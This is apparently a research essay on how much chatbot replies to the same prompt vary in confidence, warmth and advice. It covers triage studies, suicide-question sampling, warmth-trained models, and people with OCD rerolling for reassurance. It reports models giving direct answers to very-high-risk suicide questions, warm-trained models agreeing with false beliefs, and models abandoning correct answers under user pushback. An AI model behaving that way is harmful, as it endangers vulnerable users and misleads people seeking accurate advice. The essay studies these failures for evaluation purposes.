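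The two scores should also come from separate runs of the judge, or from different raters, because someone who has just rated a reply as kind may then rate it as more convincing, which would inflate the correlation between the scores. Random scoring errors weaken the correlation. If each scorer has a reliability of 0.56, as in the earlier worked example, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as about 0.34.

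## Judging whether the spread can do harm

Expressive spread is a safety problem when replies that differ only in voice lead people to make different decisions, and those decisions have serious consequences. Otherwise, the variation may make a product feel erratic, but it isn't dangerous.

Suppose that 90 in 100 people with a changing mole would book an appointment after reading the confident reply, and 75 in 100 after reading the hedged one. For 15 in 100, the decision then depends on which reply they get. If one in fifty of these moles is a melanoma, 3 in every 1,000 people have a melanoma and would book an appointment only if they got the confident reply. A 15-point difference in how many people believe an answer about a film director would hurt nobody.

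A researcher could run this test directly by sampling a model many times, keeping the replies that make the same claim, showing each participant one of them at random, and recording what the participant decides. Experiments so far have mostly set the tone deliberately instead. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) took a neutral answer and had a language model add phrases such as "Undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure", keeping the content and level of detail the same. This isolates the effect of wording fairly well, though one of the hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", comes close to withdrawing the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* assigned the tone at random, regardless of whether the explanation contained an error. Sampling would do the same if a model's tone were unrelated to its accuracy.

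### Whether a hedge changes what people do

A puzzle experiment offers good evidence that hedges can change decisions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a person telling GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. After reading the model's message about a move, participants said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Most participants could not see which piece the model had placed. About 64% of the moves were wrong.

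One group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely. Another group read the same messages, but with a hedge added to about half of those about wrong moves. The first group accepted 57.1% of the wrong moves and the second accepted 36.4% (p = .049 for the difference).

The reported p-value of .049 is almost certainly the corrected figure, so the result appears to have narrowly survived correction for multiple comparisons. Poelitz and colleagues call the result significant after correcting for 60 comparisons with the Holm method, and an uncorrected .049 could not have passed that correction. An uncorrected .049 would also be odd for a difference this large between groups of 42, because nearly every participant would have to have accepted either all of the wrong moves or none of them.

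In that experiment, the researchers used the true answers to put hedges only on wrong moves. A fifth group read messages hedged by a rule that a real product could use. The rule added a hedge whenever the model, asked separately, spread its stated probabilities over many pieces. On these moves, the model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Of the 42 moves that the rule hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, close to the 64% of all moves that were wrong.

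This makes the fifth group a reasonable stand-in for people using a model that hedges at random. The table shows how many people in 100 would accept a move, based on the fifth group's results for hedged replies and the unhedged group's results for the same moves. The middle column is for a model that hedges in half its samples.

| | Never hedges | Hedges in half its samples | Always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
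| Wrong move | 57 | 49 | 41 |
| Right move | 87 | 68 | 49 |

Random hedging would stop 8 people in 100 from accepting a wrong move, but it would also stop 19 in 100 from accepting a right one. Acceptance would become a poorer guide to accuracy, because the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves would shrink from 30 percentage points to 19.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. By these figures, a model that is right nine times in ten should always hedge if accepting a wrong answer does at least 21 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and otherwise never hedge. Hedging in half the samples is never the best of the three options, because the total harm changes in a straight line with the share of hedged replies and so is lowest when the model either always hedges or never does.

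These figures are uncertain. The drop from 87% to 49% rests on only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test. The drop from 57% to 41% was not significant (p = .22), although well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of the moves they were attached to by 24.8 points (p = .014). Participants also read a series of messages, and those who saw well-placed hedges became warier of unhedged wrong moves too, accepting 37% of them instead of 51%. A person who reads one reply about a mole has no such series to compare it with. The experiment measured stated intentions about a puzzle, so it supports the first part of the harm test but provides no evidence on the second.

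Much of the variation in voice changes no decision. Someone who has already decided to see a doctor will go whether the reply says "Yes" or "Probably, yes". A large standard deviation in decisiveness therefore doesn't establish harm. Content also matters. In the puzzle experiment, adding the precise descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21.2 points, about as much as adding the hedges did, without changing how confident the messages sounded.

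But voice can still do harm even if its average effect is near zero. A comforting reply might calm one reader enough to book an appointment and another enough to put it off. If these effects cancel out, the same number of people book appointments after each voice, even though the voice changed both readers' decisions. Researchers can look for this by splitting the results by a trait measured beforehand, such as participants' anxiety about their health.

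### When the average is right

The simplest argument that spread is dangerous is that each person acts on one draw, so the right average confidence doesn't protect them.

This is true of each person after the draw. Before it, everyone faces the same odds, so whether spread adds to the total harm depends on how people respond to confidence. Let a(d) be the share of people who act on advice given with decisiveness d. If decisiveness has mean m and standard deviation s, the share who act is approximately

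a(m) + ½ a″(m) s²

where a″ measures how sharply the response curve bends. If the curve is a straight line, the second term is zero. Replies scattered around 0.7 then lead exactly as many people to act as replies that are all at 0.7, and the spread changes only who they are.

At the other extreme, suppose that everyone sees a doctor when the model's decisiveness is above 0.6 and nobody does when it is below. If 0.7 is the right average, spread does harm, because a steady model at 0.7 sends everyone, while a model that averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15 fails to send a quarter of them. If the average is wrongly set at 0.5, spread limits the harm, because the variable model still sends a quarter of people while the steady one sends nobody.

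The formula also supports the reply that an error in average confidence may matter more than spread. An error of size b in the mean changes the share who act by about a′(m) × b, where a′ is the slope of the curve. In an invented example with a slope of 1, an error of 0.1 changes the share by 10 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.15 changes it by about 2 points if the slope falls by 0.2 for each 0.1 increase in decisiveness. If the curve has a sharp threshold, spread could matter more than the error in the mean. An experiment needs at least three levels of confidence to detect a bend in the curve. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* has enough levels, but the puzzle experiment doesn't.

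Someone who rerolls and keeps the reply they like best isn't getting a random draw, so these averages don't apply to them.

### When two people get different urgency

If two people describe the same symptoms and one gets a much more urgent-sounding reply, the model has treated them unequally for no reason, even if the total harm is unchanged. But human advisers also vary, perhaps by more.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) measured both how much clinicians disagreed and how much chatbots' answers varied when a request was repeated. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment, and had 50 clinicians rate them. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were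 far more consistent over three identical requests, with an intraclass correlation of 0.971. Differences among the cases and chatbots therefore accounted for about 97% of the variance in the chatbots' urgency ratings.

That comparison favors the chatbots because it sets disagreement between different clinicians against one chatbot's agreement with itself. A closer match would be one clinician judging the same case twice. The cases also ranged from routine to emergency, which raises the correlation, and the temperature was only 0.2. Average accuracy varied by chatbot, from 42.0% to 71.8%.

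Disagreement among clinicians is a fair benchmark for someone choosing between a chatbot and a clinic, but it is a weaker defence of variation that a company could easily remove. Patients also generally know that another doctor might give a different opinion, while a chatbot user may not realise that the same model could have sounded much less sure.

Advice varies more in telephone triage. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 written cases to choose one of five urgency levels. The level changed at least once in 20% of the cases, or 26% when the model could search the web. Two callers with the same case would get different levels less often than that. The agreement score for the ten runs, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.892, implies that two runs gave different levels at most 11% of the time.

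Most of the errors would remain if this variation disappeared. The model averaged about 17 errors per run across the 50 cases, and it got 12 of those cases wrong on all ten runs, so resampling would not have fixed roughly 70% of the errors in a typical run. The wrong advice was usually too urgent.

The psychiatric test contains a more dangerous example of a steady error. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, and stated high confidence in all 23. Sampling those cases again would probably have shown little variation in stated confidence, since 95.6% of all ratings were high. Safer answers would have recommended immediate assessment, or at least stated lower confidence on average.

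Differences in how patients write can also lead to different advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite patients' descriptions in a more colourful or a more uncertain tone. GPT-4o's accuracy on three yes-or-no decisions about care fell by 10 points with the colourful versions. Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers also looked at only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across four kinds of rewriting, including changes to the patient's gender, while individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. This unequal treatment comes from differences in the input rather than from resampling, and each model's answer was the majority of three runs, which removes some of the sampling variation.

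All three studies measured advice, but none scored whether two replies recommending the same urgency sounded different. The unequal treatment they show is therefore factual spread. Telling one person to go today and another to go next week is a bigger problem than a difference in tone.

### What a single run can miss

An evaluation that samples one reply per prompt can miss a rare bad reply. The best-known study to sample many more replies per prompt is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), published in *Psychiatric Services* and led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation.

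*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes how McBain's team wrote 30 questions related to suicide and 13 clinicians rated the risk of answering each one directly. In late 2024, the team put every question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, collecting 9,000 replies. Two researchers marked each reply as direct if it gave the specific information requested, or nondirect if it deflected, generalised or refused. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* lists the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

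| Clinicians' risk rating | ChatGPT, direct | Claude, direct | Gemini, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 78% figure pools several high-risk questions, so it does not mean that ChatGPT answered each one about four times in five. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said that ChatGPT answered one of the questions, about poisons, every time.

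There were five high-risk questions, so ChatGPT's average on the other four was 72.5%. It may have answered each of those about three times in four, or it may have always answered two, answered a third 90% of the time and never answered the fourth. By the law of total variance, variation between runs of the same question would make up 93% of the total variance across all five questions in the first case and 10% in the second. The pooled percentage is the same in both cases, but only in the first would chance decide whether most users got an answer.

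In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to three newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again 100 times each. GPT-5.1 gave a direct answer to one very-high-risk question in 81% of runs, so a tester who asked it once would have had a 19% chance of missing this. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.17% over the six very-high-risk questions, which matches one direct answer in 600 replies. A tester who drew one of the 100 replies to each question would have had a 1% chance of finding it. Most of the team works for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot, though that doesn't affect this arithmetic.

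Rare replies matter because so many people use these models. If a million people ask a question and 1% get a dangerous answer, 10,000 people are put at risk. A thoroughly dismissive reply to a frightened person could be just as rare and as easy to miss.

This is a strong argument for drawing more samples, as Larsen's work on unstable refusals also suggests, but a weaker one for reducing the spread. Making a model steadier could remove the one bad reply in 100, or it could mean that a prompt that gets a bad reply 81% of the time gets one every time. The suicide studies also provide little evidence about tone. Replies that give the information differ in content from replies that withhold it, and although McBain's team noted whether nondirect replies suggested seeking help, nobody scored how warm or certain the replies sounded.

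### Whether the warmer reply is less accurate

Differences in warmth between samples would be more worrying if the warmest sample were also the most likely to be wrong. An experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026 seems to suggest this, but only indirectly, because it compared different models rather than different samples from the same model.

Ibrahim and colleagues had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the warmer replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Each warm model and its original answered the same questions on four subjects, with 500 questions per subject except conspiracy theories, which had 125. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

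| Questions | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four subjects | 7.4 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All four, user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, errors rose by 10 to 30 points. That is well above the averages for plain questions, for which 7.4 is the better figure to quote.

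The experiment is good evidence that training for warmth caused the extra errors. When the team trained three of the models on cold rewrites instead, changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result. Warm replies were shorter, but error rates still differed by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. General knowledge and school mathematics scores didn't fall much in any model except Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

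Some of the extra errors came with a change of tone. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), Oxford's press release on the study, quotes a warm model that was asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. It replied that there were "lots of differing opinions", while the original model said yes. This is not expressive spread, because the content of the two replies differs. Two replies that make the same claim are equally accurate, however warm they are. It is still unclear whether, among all the samples for a prompt, the warm ones make wrong claims more often.

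Comparing a model before and after it is trained to be warmer doesn't show whether its warm replies are less accurate than its cool ones, because the training changes both kinds. Suppose that 20% of the original model's replies are warm, and that it is wrong 10% of the time whether a reply is warm or cool. After training, 80% of its replies are warm, and it is wrong 17% of the time for both kinds. The warmer model is less accurate, but within each model, warm replies are as accurate as cool ones. The same overall figures could also arise if each model's warm replies were more accurate than its cool ones.

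Ibrahim and colleagues also found signs of the trade-off when they instructed a model to be warmer. This test is closer to the question because it leaves the model unchanged, but it changes the prompt, so the warmer replies are still not resamples of the same prompt.

A suitable test would use one untrained model and questions that it answers correctly only some of the time, since questions it always gets right can't show whether warmth affects accuracy. The researcher would draw 50 replies to each question, score their warmth, and compare the error rates of the warmer and cooler halves. The comparison should be made within each question because a model might be both warmer and less accurate on distressing topics. The warmth scorer should not know which answers are right, and ideally should see the replies with the answer removed.

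If the cooler replies were wrong 40% of the time, detecting a difference of 7.4 points with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 700 warm and 700 cool replies. That is 28 questions with 50 replies each, and more would be needed if the effect varies from question to question. It would be worth including a version of each question in which the user is sad and states a false belief, since the trained models did especially badly on such prompts.

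A correlation in this test would not establish the cause. A warm opening might lead the model to agree with the user, or the model might open warmly because it was already going to agree. To find out which, the researcher could write several warm and several neutral opening sentences, assign one at random to each run, and have the model continue from it. If the replies with warm openings were wrong more often, the warm tone would be causing the extra errors.

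## Finding out whether people who reroll want reassurance

Someone who rerolls until they feel calmer will often get a calming reply, even if most of the model's replies are measured in tone. Suppose one reply in five to the mole question is fully reassuring. The chance that five replies include at least one fully reassuring reply is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

The more the replies vary, the more reassuring the best one tends to be. Suppose each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it would settle a worried reader's doubt, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of five scores then averages 0.6 + 1.16 × 0.2, or about 0.83. Halving the standard deviation lowers that to about 0.72. A normal distribution puts a few scores above 1, but capping them at 1 only lowers the 0.83 to 0.82.

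Halving the spread matters more to someone who wants a particular level of reassurance. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a fifth of replies score above 0.77. With 0.1, fewer than 5% do, and the chance of getting at least one such reply in five draws falls from 67% to 21%. Someone who keeps rerolling until they get one would need about 22 draws on average instead of 5. A steadier model could leave some people with a less reassuring reply and keep others rerolling for longer.

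These figures assume that each reroll is independent of the replies before it. If pressing the button prompts the model to give a different reply, as Polverini and Gregorcic's experience in 2023 suggested, a very reassuring reply could appear sooner.

People can also choose between replies by their factual claims. In the earlier example, six of ten replies called the mole probably harmless and four recommended seeing a doctor. At those rates, someone who rerolls until a reply says "harmless" will get one within five draws 99% of the time, while someone who reads all five and goes with the majority will settle on "harmless" 68% of the time.

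The calculations assume that people select for reassurance, but they aren't evidence that people do. If someone rerolls because a table came out badly and stops when the table looks right, the reply they keep will be no more reassuring than average, unless good tables tend to appear in more reassuring replies.

### Other reasons to reroll

Few studies have asked people why they regenerate a response. *ReSpark* (2025) tested a tool that writes data reports with a language model, and two users explained why they regenerated text. One wasn't sure what he wanted but knew what he didn't want. The other preferred not to type, so he kept regenerating until a result was acceptable.

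Typed requests suggest further reasons for rerolling. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) categorizes students' messages to ChatGPT, with examples that include requests for simpler words, a paragraph instead of a list, and an essay about 300 words shorter. Other examples begin "no i meant" and correct a misreading. A student who didn't want to explain the problem could have pressed "regenerate" instead.

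Each reason should leave a different pattern in a log that keeps the discarded replies.

| Reason to reroll | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| An error | The kept reply is more accurate than the discarded ones |
| A refusal | The person stops at the first reply that answers the question |
| Length or format | The kept reply differs in length or layout, but not consistently in comfort |
| A misread request | The person stops when a reply addresses the right question, or rewords the prompt |
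| Curiosity | The person carries on after a good reply, often with creative prompts |
| Checking for agreement | The person stops once several replies make the same claim |
| Reassurance | The person stops at a comforting or confident reply, and may return to the same worry later |

Checking for agreement is the hardest of these to tell apart from reassurance seeking, because a worried person may do both. If three replies in a row recommend seeing a doctor, someone checking for agreement should stop, while someone seeking reassurance would be more likely to keep rerolling. If people stop when replies agree that a symptom is harmless but continue when replies agree that they should see a doctor, that would suggest they want reassurance.

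Wanting reassurance is also quite ordinary. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answering quiz questions could click a button to see a model's answer. One participant clicked when unsure, or to "feel more assured of my own answer". Nothing about this suggests a disorder, though it was a first request rather than a reroll.

### What patients and clinicians describe

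The most detailed accounts of people repeatedly asking chatbots for reassurance are about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions, which are unwanted recurring thoughts, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the distress those thoughts cause. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. The relief soon fades, the doubt returns, and the person asks again.

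In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing, or asking it to make decisions. One poster had started sending their worries to ChatGPT instead of to friends, who now seemed to think the poster was better. Another found ChatGPT harder to stop using than a search engine because it addressed the specifics of each worry.

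The 31% comes from a sample of forum posts, so it is not a rate for people with OCD. Barkhuff searched the forum for "AI" and "ChatGPT", took the first 100 suitable results as Reddit sorted them by relevance, and was the only person to code them. People who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post there. None of the posts quoted in the findings mentions a reroll button.

Interviews with patients have so far focused on treatment. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews conducted between May and December 2024 with 24 adults who reported having OCD. Participants valued reassurance from clinicians and doubted that AI could replace it. But the interview guide's only question about AI concerned its use by doctors and therapists, so the study can't show how often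 participants sought reassurance from a chatbot.

A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use closely resembles the mole example. Ashton, a 17-year-old with OCD, feared skin cancer and had spent two months uploading photographs of marks on his skin to an AI system. The system consistently told him that the marks were not obviously concerning. His relief never lasted, and each new mark started another round of checking.

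Ashton's case suggests that repeated asking doesn't depend on variation between replies, since the answers he got were consistent and, according to the case notes, medically reasonable. A study of rerolls would also miss his case, because each photograph made a new prompt.

Other clinicians describe similar behaviour. Karr, a psychologist writing for the International OCD Foundation, gives the example of "finding creative ways to ask ChatGPT" whether one might have harmed someone. Karr also cites research in which people tended to seek reassurance online rather than from others when they felt ashamed. If that holds for chatbots, rerolling may be especially appealing, because the person can repeat the question without retyping it. Friars and Flynn (2025), in *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, worry that chatbots lack the social cues that help people recognise when they have asked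 enough. The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude made a similar point in an interview with Crisis Now. The case report *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (2026) describes reassurance seeking as part of one person's dependence on AI.

Only Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, describe rerolling. They write that a person can have a reply rephrased and regenerated "until the answer matches the doubt". They worry that this interferes with exposure therapy, in which patients face a fear without seeking relief and learn that the feared outcome doesn't follow. They present this as a hypothesis and note that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens that learning. By their account, a model that hedges should do less harm because it supplies less certainty.

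Researchers have measured chatbot use and dependence, but not how many people reroll for reassurance. In a survey described in PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, 36% of psychologists had noticed patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients were dependent or whether they wanted reassurance. Mokhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 sample of 499 American adults with mental health conditions, nearly half of whom had used chatbots for psychological support. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Anxiety and rerolling could likewise be linked because anxious people reroll more, even if rerolling doesn't make anyone more anxious.

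Two surveys may help. In December 2025, an ethics board cleared Jon Grant's pilot survey of chatbot use in OCD (*Notification of Exempt Determination*, 2025). In *OCD, Suicide, AI*, the psychologist Logan Smith invites people to take part in a study of whether people with OCD use AI for reassurance, and whether those who do have more severe symptoms. No results from either appear to have been published. Reassurance seeking with chatbots is well documented, but the share of rerolls it accounts for is still unknown.

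### What logs and experiments show

Chat logs could provide that share, but existing analyses have focused on what people type. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of conversations, and labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the WildChat sample, users' second messages contained some feedback on the model's first reply in 30 of 34 cases.

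Their labels for negative feedback cover rewording the request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for missing information, but none is for worry. "Are you sure it's harmless?" would probably be labeled as asking for missing information, and clicking "regenerate" leaves no message to label.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu and colleagues sampled and were about equally common whether or not negative feedback followed. Refusals therefore explain few typed complaints, but they could explain a larger share of rerolls, because someone who gets a refusal may reroll without typing a complaint.

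Automatic labelling was too weak to find something as subtle as reassurance seeking. GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the feedback that people had labelled in the 109 conversations. The users may also have been unusual. WildChat users got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations, which may have discouraged them from writing about private fears. LMSYS users came to compare models.

In the bachelor's thesis *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) classifies a Reddit post as reassurance seeking if it concerns a perceived threat and shows at least one further sign, such as demanding certainty or continuing to ask after earlier reassurance. Three people who applied these rules to 100 posts agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and GPT-5.4 agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with one another. Because a reroll repeats the prompt, rules like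 these can show whether the original question sought reassurance, but not why the person asked for another reply.

Wang also gave 360 of the posts to four models. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, found excessive certainty in 68% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% from GPT-5.4 itself, 96% from Gemma 4 31B and 98% from Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of that certainty was justified. For example, one flagged reply correctly told a user that fear of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, can't cause the disease.

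Each model answered each post only once, so these percentages can't be used as the "one in five" in the selection arithmetic. They don't show how much replies to a single prompt vary, and neither does ChatGPT's pooled 78% on the high-risk suicide questions. If replies to the same prompt hardly vary, rerolling makes little difference.

Psychologists have found that people often test a belief by looking for cases that fit it. In a classic task, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" will usually try 8-10-12, which fits the guess, rather than a sequence that could prove it wrong.

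In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a version of this game with GPT-5.1 in which the rule was "all even numbers". Of the participants who played with the default model, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random examples that fitted it. The default model also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to agree with them. Their mathematical analysis shows that if people treat examples chosen to fit their guess as independent evidence, they become surer of the guess without, on average, getting closer to the truth.

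Someone who rerolls and counts only the calming replies would bias the evidence in a similar way, though the person would be selecting it instead of the model. This is an inference, because participants in the experiment never chose among several replies to the same question. Typing the question again can also push the model toward a different answer. Batista and Griffiths cite a study in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed.

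A person who reads all the replies before deciding avoids selecting only the calming ones. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested how trust changed when 19 people saw either one GPT-4 reply or ten at once, drawn at a temperature of 1. It found no significant change. But comparing each of 19 people with themselves can reliably detect only shifts of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, and the researchers also split the participants among four questions.

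The interviews are more informative. One participant said that ten replies gave "a little bit more confirmation", and another found the model reliable because the replies overlapped. A third said that disagreement between replies would lower their trust, but that varied replies made the model seem knowledgeable.

Agreement among replies is only a rough check on whether an answer is right. One of the questions was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Of ten replies printed in the paper, eight began by naming Keira, even though the puzzle says she is the oldest in her family. Someone checking for agreement would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

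Noticing contradictions can make people more careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with prepared replies from a fictional model. Participants relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any, and the researchers used naturally occurring contradictions rather than assigning them at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The contradictions were also within a single reply, whereas someone who rerolls sees conflicting replies one at a time and may treat the latest one as a correction.

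### Designing the missing study

To study why people reroll, researchers need volunteers who use a chat product whose reroll button resends exactly the same input. They should save every reply, including the discarded ones, and record which one each person kept. Copying a reply or continuing the conversation from it could count as keeping it. Separate runs of a judge model, not shown which reply the person kept, would then score each reply for how accurate, decisive and comforting it is.

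The main test is whether comfort predicts stopping when accuracy is the same. If h_ij is the probability that person i stops at the jth reply they see, a suitable model is

log[h_ij / (1 − h_ij)] = α_j + β_C C_ij + β_A A_ij + β_D D_ij + β_L L_ij

where C is comfort, A is accuracy, D is decisiveness and L is length. The term α_j allows people to become more or less likely to stop as the replies add up. If comfort is measured in standard deviations and β_C is 0.7, a reply that is one standard deviation more comforting doubles the odds of stopping.

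The analysis should compare replies to the same prompt, preferably ones that make the same claim, so that they are equally accurate. It should also score how well each reply justifies its answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants were less likely to ask follow-up questions when a reply included an explanation or sources, so people might stop rerolling at a comforting reply because it is also better supported.

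Random sampling makes this test stronger than most studies of logs. When two people send the same prompt, chance determines which of them gets the more comforting first reply. If people who get the less comforting reply reroll more often, differences between the people probably don't explain it. Other differences between the replies still could, so the statistical model includes the other scores.

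A positive β_C would not establish reassurance seeking, because people may prefer a kind reply for the same reason they prefer a well-written one. If they want reassurance, comfort should matter more to people who were anxious before they asked, and more in questions about threats than in questions about recipes. A short anxiety scale before the conversation would help test this, as would the Reassurance Seeking Questionnaire. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave that questionnaire to 53 patients and 591 other people. Patients with more severe symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance, so they may also pay closer attention to a reply's wording.

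The study could also ask people how they knew when to stop. Zaboski and colleagues consider this question especially informative, and they distinguish people who stop when a task is finished from people who stop when an answer feels right. But the *ReSpark* user who regenerated until a result was acceptable also followed his own sense of what was right, apparently without anxiety, so the question is most useful alongside the anxiety scale.

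Estimating the share of rerolls that come from reassurance seeking is harder than showing that comfort matters. The earlier scores had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. People who hold out for a reply in the top fifth will keep replies that score 0.88 on average, compared with 0.6 for people who don't care about reassurance. If all the kept replies average 0.67, a quarter of the people who reroll might be holding out for reassurance, but the same average could arise if everyone had a slight preference for it. Distinguishing these cases requires several reroll sessions from each person.

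The second part of the study would randomise how much the replies vary in comfort. Every reply would recommend, equally decisively, seeing a doctor about the mole within two weeks. Everyone would see the same moderately comforting first reply. Those who pressed "regenerate" would then get replies from one of two pools. Both pools would have the same average comfort, but comfort would vary widely between replies in one and only slightly in the other.

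The difference in rerolls between the two pools should depend on why people reroll. Based on the earlier figures and a limit of five rerolls, someone who wants a reply in the top fifth would reroll 3.4 times on average with the wide pool and 4.6 times with the narrow one. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) suggests that contradictory or variable answers could prolong the doubts of people with health anxiety, in which case the wide pool would lead to more rerolls. If comfort doesn't matter, the two pools should lead to about the same number. Some people in the narrow group may give up early, so the researchers should also check whether the replies people keep are more comforting than the average for their pool.

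The study needs far fewer people if the researchers assign them to groups only when they first press the button. Detecting a difference in anxiety of 0.3 standard deviations, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 175 people who reroll in each group. If one person in five rerolls, the researchers need to recruit about 1,750 people. If they assigned everyone at the start and compared the whole groups, the effect would shrink to 0.06 standard deviations and they would need about 8,700.

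The researchers should measure anxiety immediately after the conversation and again the next day, because relief that fades overnight is part of the pattern clinicians describe. They should also record whether people ask about the mole again and whether they book an appointment. A comforting reply would be helpful if it lowered anxiety without delaying the appointment, but it could be dangerous if people felt better and didn't book one.

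Logs of people's worries are sensitive, and fear of exposure can cause distress. One poster in Barkhuff's sample had confessed to ChatGPT, then panicked on realising that the conversations weren't private and couldn't be deleted. The researchers should run the judge model on their own computers, delete the text once they have checked the scores, and let participants withdraw their data until then. If they publish examples, they can follow Barkhuff, who reworded every quotation and checked that a web search didn't easily lead back to the original post.

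## Deciding whether training should narrow the spread

A developer who wants more consistent confidence and tone should train for the right level of confidence in each claim and let the spread shrink as a result. Training for consistency alone can make a model always overconfident or always soothing. It can also remove the disagreements between samples that help reveal errors.

### Four things training could change

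The table uses the ten replies about the mole, six of which call it probably harmless while four recommend seeing a doctor this week.

| What varies | In the mole example | Reasonable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a claim | "See a doctor" averages 0.7, though only four replies in ten recommend it | Move it to the right level |
| Expressive spread | "Probably harmless" ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 | Narrow it |
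| Factual spread | Replies give two different pieces of advice | Correct the advice |
| Variation between questions | The model should sound less sure about this mole than about whether sunburn damages skin | Keep it |

When average confidence is too high or too low, training needs to shift the average. OpenAI made this kind of change in February 2026, when it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound "more measured and grounded in tone", according to its release notes. Such a change can leave the spread as wide as before. It makes sense to correct the average before narrowing the spread because, as the earlier threshold example showed, spread can limit the harm when the average is wrong.

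Making the advice consistent helps only if that advice is right. If a person asking about a mole should see a doctor, a model that gives the answer "probably harmless" in all ten samples is worse than one that gives it in six.

Confidence has to differ between easy and hard questions to be informative. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

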